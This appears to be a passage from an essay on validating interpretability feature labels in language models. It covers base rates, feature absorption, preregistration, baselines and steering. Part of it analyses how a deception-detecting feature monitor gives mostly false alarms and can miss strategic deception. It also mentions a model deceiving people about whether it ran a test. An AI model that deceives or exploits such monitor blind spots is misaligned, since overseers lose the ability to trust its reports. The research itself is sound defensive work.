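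A feature's label can also score well on a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, yet produce many wrong predictions on ordinary text. Suppose predictions based on the label are right for 90 percent of each kind of passage, and the feature is active on one passage in 1,000. Among a million ordinary passages, 900 predicted activations would be right and 99,900 would be wrong. Like Neurosynth's even prior, a balanced test makes rare and common things comparable but doesn't show how often a prediction will be right in practice.

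Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may reflect the skill of the model making the predictions more than the quality of the label, and that language models often write labels that are too broad. They see growing demand for tests of how a feature affects the model's output, because a label based only on inputs may not describe that effect.

A feature can also be inactive where its label implies it should be active, as Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" feature was on the French phrase. The sparsity penalty can cause such gaps because it can favor one "blue square" feature over separate features for color and shape. Similarly, if a model has one direction for words that begin with S and another for the word "short," an autoencoder may learn one feature that combines the two. The "begins with S" feature would then be active on most S words but not on "short."

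Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption. It is hard to notice from the examples that activate the feature most strongly, because they all begin with S. To find the exceptions, researchers have to check a list of S words for ones that leave the feature inactive. If a feature for deception had the same gap, its inactivity would be poor evidence that the model was being honest.

### A deception alarm

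Suppose a company monitors a model with a feature that is active on 90 percent of deceptive outputs and 1 percent of honest ones, and one output in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million outputs, 100 are deceptive and 999,900 are honest. The feature is active on 90 of the deceptive outputs and 9,999 of the honest ones. When it is active, the chance that the output is deceptive is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9 percent.

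The feature's Bayes factor is 90, which would count as very strong evidence by the usual convention. The low result comes entirely from the base rate:

| Share of outputs that are deceptive | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

A developer who tested the feature on equal numbers of deceptive and honest outputs would get the result in the first row. If only 1 in 10,000 outputs were deceptive, the feature could be active on only about 0.009 percent of honest outputs for half of its activations to be correct, a rate about 110 times lower.

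Showing that a feature meets this standard takes a lot of data. If it raises no false alarms on 1,000 honest outputs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, there would be 3,000 false alarms per million outputs, and about 3 percent of alarms would be correct. Ruling out a rate above 0.009 percent would take more than 33,000 honest outputs with no false alarms.

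Counting alarms does not help much either. A million honest outputs would produce about 10,000 alarms, and chance would typically shift that total by about 100. The 100 deceptive outputs add only about 89 alarms, so the total would look normal.

The alarm could still be useful for deciding which outputs to examine. A reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged outputs on average to find a deceptive one, compared with 10,000 outputs without the alarm. A second check with the same error rates would leave 81 deceptive outputs and about 100 honest ones, so about 45 percent of the outputs flagged by both checks would be deceptive. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both respond to fiction about spies, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

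A feature can respond to deception as a subject, as in fiction about spies, without the model deceiving anyone. The model may also represent deception while it summarizes a fraud trial, writes a villain's dialogue or explains why a user's email looks like a scam. Researchers can record these activations exactly, but the recording doesn't show which process produced them. The model also doesn't always use the information that researchers can read from its activations.

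Mouraux and Iannetti's advice about pain therefore applies to deception too. Honest outputs about the weather are as weak a comparison as a gentle touch is for pain. A better test would use honest outputs that involve lies, secrets or pretending, much as Smith and colleagues tested their harmful-intent probes on harmless requests about harmful text. Researchers would also need examples of the model deceiving someone about an ordinary subject, such as whether it ran a test, without any mention of lying.

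## How can a study move from discovery to confirmation?

Testing a deception feature on honest stories about spies is one part of a longer process. A study that goes all the way from discovery to confirmation could follow these steps:

1. Decide whether anyone can name the concept in advance.
2. Collect inputs that cover the intended use, and set some aside for testing.
3. Check that the method recovers concepts already known to be present.
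4. Compare its output with a null baseline and across repeated runs.
5. Fix the label and its predictions before looking at the test data.
6. Test the label on inputs that break natural correlations.
7. Intervene, and look for effects elsewhere in the model.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a similar procedure that begins with registering hypotheses and ends with measuring how well a feature works as a monitor. Registering hypotheses first suits concepts that researchers can already name. After unsupervised discovery, researchers need to make further predictions, because they can't predict how a particular feature will behave before they find it.

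### Where to start

A named concept is the better starting point when a developer worries about a specific risk, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. It is an even better choice when labeled examples exist, because researchers can train a probe on some of them and measure its error rates on the rest. Those error rates are necessary for setting an alarm threshold.

Starting with discovery in such a case mostly wastes effort. Researchers would have to search tens of thousands of features for ones about weapons, and would still need labeled examples to learn how often those features are wrong. They would probably end up with a worse detector too, as Smith and colleagues did when they tried to detect harmful intent.

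It is better to start with discovery when a model is unfamiliar or when researchers are mainly worried about missing something. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison of two versions of the language model OLMo 2, in which researchers used autoencoder features to find that the larger version was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would." Probably no one would have thought to train a probe for this skill in advance.

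In such a case, starting with a named concept is the more dangerous mistake because it is hard to notice. A probe for weapons scores every input for weapons and nothing else. A developer who runs 20 such probes and finds no problem may conclude that the model has no serious faults. Vision researchers overlooked the brain's response to food for years in much the same way. Developers can run probes for the risks they know about while searching for others.

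### Inputs that match the intended use

A feature's label can be accurate for one kind of text but not for another. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A program can convert one script exactly into the other without changing the words or meaning. Karne selected features in Gemma 3 that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes." The table shows how often these features in a late layer failed to activate on other versions of the same sentences.

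| Version of the sentence | Feature inactive |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 7.3% |
| Russian translation | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin letters | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic letters | 34.6% |

Karne acknowledges that choosing features that were active in English and Russian made those two languages look better. But this selection can't explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts, which probably arises because Serbian Cyrillic is rare in the training data. The labels don't show these gaps, so anyone who plans to monitor Serbian text has to test the features in Serbian.

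Researchers should also divide their inputs before they begin, using one part to find features, another to label them and a third to test the labels. This prevents circular analysis, but a random division isn't always enough. If the inputs come from a few sentence templates, a feature that responds to one template will do equally well in every part. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which includes a test of subject-verb agreement, avoids this problem by using different templates and words at each stage.

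### Known concepts, random baselines and repeated runs

If a method misses concepts that are known to be present, its failure to find another concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. An autoencoder should recover concepts that a probe already detects, or features planted in artificial data, just as Norman-Haignere and colleagues' method recovered the known map of sound frequencies. Most of the autoencoder designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested failed the test with planted features.

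*Before the Choice* (2026) reports a registered test of whether a probe could read information about an option that a language model had not chosen. On 293 new pairs of examples, the probe did little better than chance. This could be because the information was not accessible in the activations or because the probe could not read information that was there.

A null baseline shows how often meaningless features would pass the same test. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) tested automatic labels for a speech model's features against such a baseline. Of 500 autoencoder features, 92 passed, compared with 17 random features and one principal component. When people then judged how well the labels fit, they scored 64 percent for features that had passed and 51 percent for those that had not, where guessing would give 50 percent. Even the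 labels that passed were only moderately accurate.

Repeated runs should test whether a feature's effect recurs, as well as its direction. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* matched features from separately trained autoencoders in image models and tested whether ablating either member of a pair had a similar effect on the output. Between 12 and 70 percent of the 2,560 pairs passed, depending on the model and layer, and the counts were almost the same on 500 new images. All 640 pairs of rescaled copies passed, so the test was not simply too strict, and none of the 3,200 pairs that involved random decoders passed.

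### Fixing the predictions

Before opening the test data, researchers should write down the feature's label, how often they expect the feature to be active with and without the concept, which inputs they will exclude, and what result would count as failure. This is called preregistration.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) shows how much freedom researchers have without a plan. It examined the circuit GPT-2 uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. Researchers could reasonably choose among several ways to find the circuit, ablate its parts and score the result, and the study planned for 18,480 combinations of these choices. Conclusions about the circuit flipped between defensible analyses at a rate of about 0.73, and the rate was still 0.57 when the conclusions left out the circuit's size.

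Researchers are more tempted to try many analyses in AI than in brain imaging because another run costs so little. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that readers never see most of these attempts. Under its template, researchers document their pilot tests and decide beforehand what to do when a model refuses to answer, since dropping the refusals can change the result.

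Researchers can also make it harder to break their own rules. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks trained on fluid flows, the software opened the sealed test data only if the registered plan was in place and unmodified. Each result in the paper has a tag showing whether the researchers fixed the rule in advance, found the result while exploring, or chose the analysis after seeing the data.

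A test set works only once. After the probe in *Before the Choice* failed, the researchers ruled out using the same data to choose a better method. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of feature absorption, shows how to continue after a failure. Its registered measure ranked cases in the opposite order from the prediction, and the researchers traced the problem to size differences among the word families they were comparing. They developed another measure on data reserved for discovery, then froze the analysis before scoring any of the held-out families.

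*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) similarly reports a result opposite to a registered prediction about the geometry of features in Gemma. Without a written prediction, a researcher could have claimed that the theory had implied this result all along.

### An invented example: the "flattery" feature

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, researchers find that the passages that activate a feature most strongly are all flattering, so they label it "flattery." In ordinary text, the feature is active on 80 percent of flattering passages and 5 percent of others, a gap of 75 percentage points. The researchers predict in writing that the gap will stay above 50 points when they compare passages that differ only in flattery.

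They then write 200 pairs of passages. The passages in each pair match in setting, topic and length, but only one contains flattery. The feature is active on 30 percent of the flattering passages and 25 percent of the neutral ones. The gap has fallen to 5 points, so the prediction has failed. The feature responds more to the usual context of flattery than to flattery itself.

To find out what that context is, the researchers sort the pairs by setting:

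| Setting | Active on flattering version | Active on neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on someone's work (50 pairs) | 48 (96%) | 45 (90%) |
| Other settings (150 pairs) | 12 (8%) | 5 (3%) |
| **All 200 pairs** | **60 (30%)** | **50 (25%)** |

The feature now seems to respond to feedback on someone's work. This would explain the original result if, in ordinary text, 82% of flattering passages were feedback but only 2% of other passages were. The feature would then be active on 0.82 × 96% + 0.18 × 8% ≈ 80% of flattering passages and 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 3% ≈ 5% of the others.

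Flattery may still have a small effect of its own. Suppose the feature responded only to the flattering version in 15 pairs and only to the neutral version in 5. The 95 percent interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 9 points, far below the 50 points the researchers predicted.

The researchers can't confirm the new label with these pairs because they chose it after seeing the results. They should write new passages that cover all four combinations of flattery and feedback. If the new label is right, the feature should be active on about 90 percent of feedback, flattering or not, and on less than 10 percent of everything else. Adding restaurant reviews would help show whether the feature responds to feedback on a person's work or to any evaluation.

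Meanwhile, the researchers may say that the feature is a useful sign of flattery in text like their original sample. If 10 percent of such passages are flattering, an active feature raises the probability of flattery to 64 percent, but at the rates found in the pairs, it would raise it only to 12 percent. The researchers should therefore not say that the feature represents flattery, or use it to measure flattery in kinds of text they have not tested.

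### How real labels have fared

The food component similarly lost its preference for food when Fang and colleagues removed the background. In language models, Ma, Liang and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on features that supposedly represent reasoning (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026). For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. Such reasoning also has distinctive words, such as "wait" and "but," so a feature could be selected for responding to those words alone.

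Ma and colleagues first inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became more active, depending on the combination, but these figures include weak responses. In the combination with the lowest total, 45 of the 100 features responded, only 23 of them strongly.

The researchers then examined 248 of the remaining features. For each one, the language model Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what the feature detected and wrote passages that contained no reasoning but should activate it. It also paraphrased passages of reasoning in ways intended to keep the feature inactive. It produced both kinds of counterexample for the features, and none of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

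This is strong evidence against taking such labels literally, but the definition was strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature could respond correctly to most ordinary text and still fail. The result would be easier to interpret alongside the pass rate for features already known to be good. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model may spread information about reasoning over many features, so the information isn't necessarily missing when single features fail.

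A feature can also stay inactive when the concept in its label is present. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), which studied models playing a game that rewards lying, reported that features labeled for deception did not activate on obvious examples of strategic deception.

A good set of test inputs also includes changes that should make no difference. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, each prompt about verb agreement has two variants. One switches the subject between singular and plural, which requires a different verb form, while the other changes only a distracting noun. A feature that represents whether the subject is singular or plural should respond to the first change but not the second.

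### Intervening and checking for side effects

If a label passes these tests, researchers still have to intervene on the feature to learn whether the model uses it as the label suggests. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting what should stay the same as well as what should change.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did this for features in two small Pythia models. Each label was simply the next token that the feature seemed to anticipate. On fresh text, the researchers ablated each feature and calculated:

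S = (added error in predicting that token − added error elsewhere) / standard error

If ablation adds 0.30 to the error for the labeled token and 0.10 to the error elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.08, then S is 2.5. A label passed if the error for its own token rose and S exceeded 1.96. Labels passed for 45 percent of the 405 features tested, compared with 0.5 percent of control features that had similar activity but different labels. The labels were evidently informative, but fewer than half passed, even though each named a single token, a much simpler concept than flattery.

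The test itself may have caused some of the failures. To check its sensitivity, the researchers ablated directions they had calculated should affect the prediction of each token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 percent of these directions, and 40 percent of the labels passed. In the larger model, the directions often had the wrong effect, so the check was uninformative. When the researchers switched features on where they were normally inactive, 65 percent of the labels passed. So a feature may still matter even if it fails a test that uses one kind of intervention.

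Munigety found features in GPT-2 that were highly selective for particular names in the task of predicting who receives something. Ablating them reduced the model's preference for the matching name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7 for the right name over the wrong one. Even with 15 ablated, the model chose the right name on 98 percent of prompts. The most selective features also tended to have the smallest effects.

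When Munigety changed the names, objects or wording, the features' effects weakened substantially, even where the features were as active as before. A test that measured only activity would have missed this. The paper refers to five preregistered hypotheses but lists seven. A dated public record would have prevented this ambiguity.

Steering can also reveal that a label describes only a feature's usual role. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a Gemma feature associated with disclaimers such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings." Without steering, 97 percent of answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer. Steering against the feature at moderate strength lowered this to 61 percent, as expected from the label. But the share of answers using a collective "we," as if the model were speaking for a group, rose from 6 percent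 to 100 percent. The answers were still coherent, so this change was not just a sign of damage. It is unclear how common such shifts are, because a preregistered screen of 50 features in another model found no other clear case.

The same study shows why researchers should check unrelated tasks. In Qwen3, suppressing any one of three features about philosophy and AI alone left recipes and instructions for changing a tire intact. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless codes in place of content. Random directions that disturbed the activations by the same amount produced such codes in 6 of 2,400 answers. In a preregistered control, suppressing five other sets of three features produced none in 360 answers, although it damaged the text in other ways.

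Random features are also a useful control for the scoring. When *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steered with a randomly chosen feature, AI judges classified six of seven outputs as expressing confusion. The judges had mistaken incoherent text for confusion, and without this control a researcher might have reported a "confusion" feature.

If a label passes testing, researchers can collect labeled examples of the concept it names, train a probe and measure the probe's error rates, as they would for a concept known from the start.
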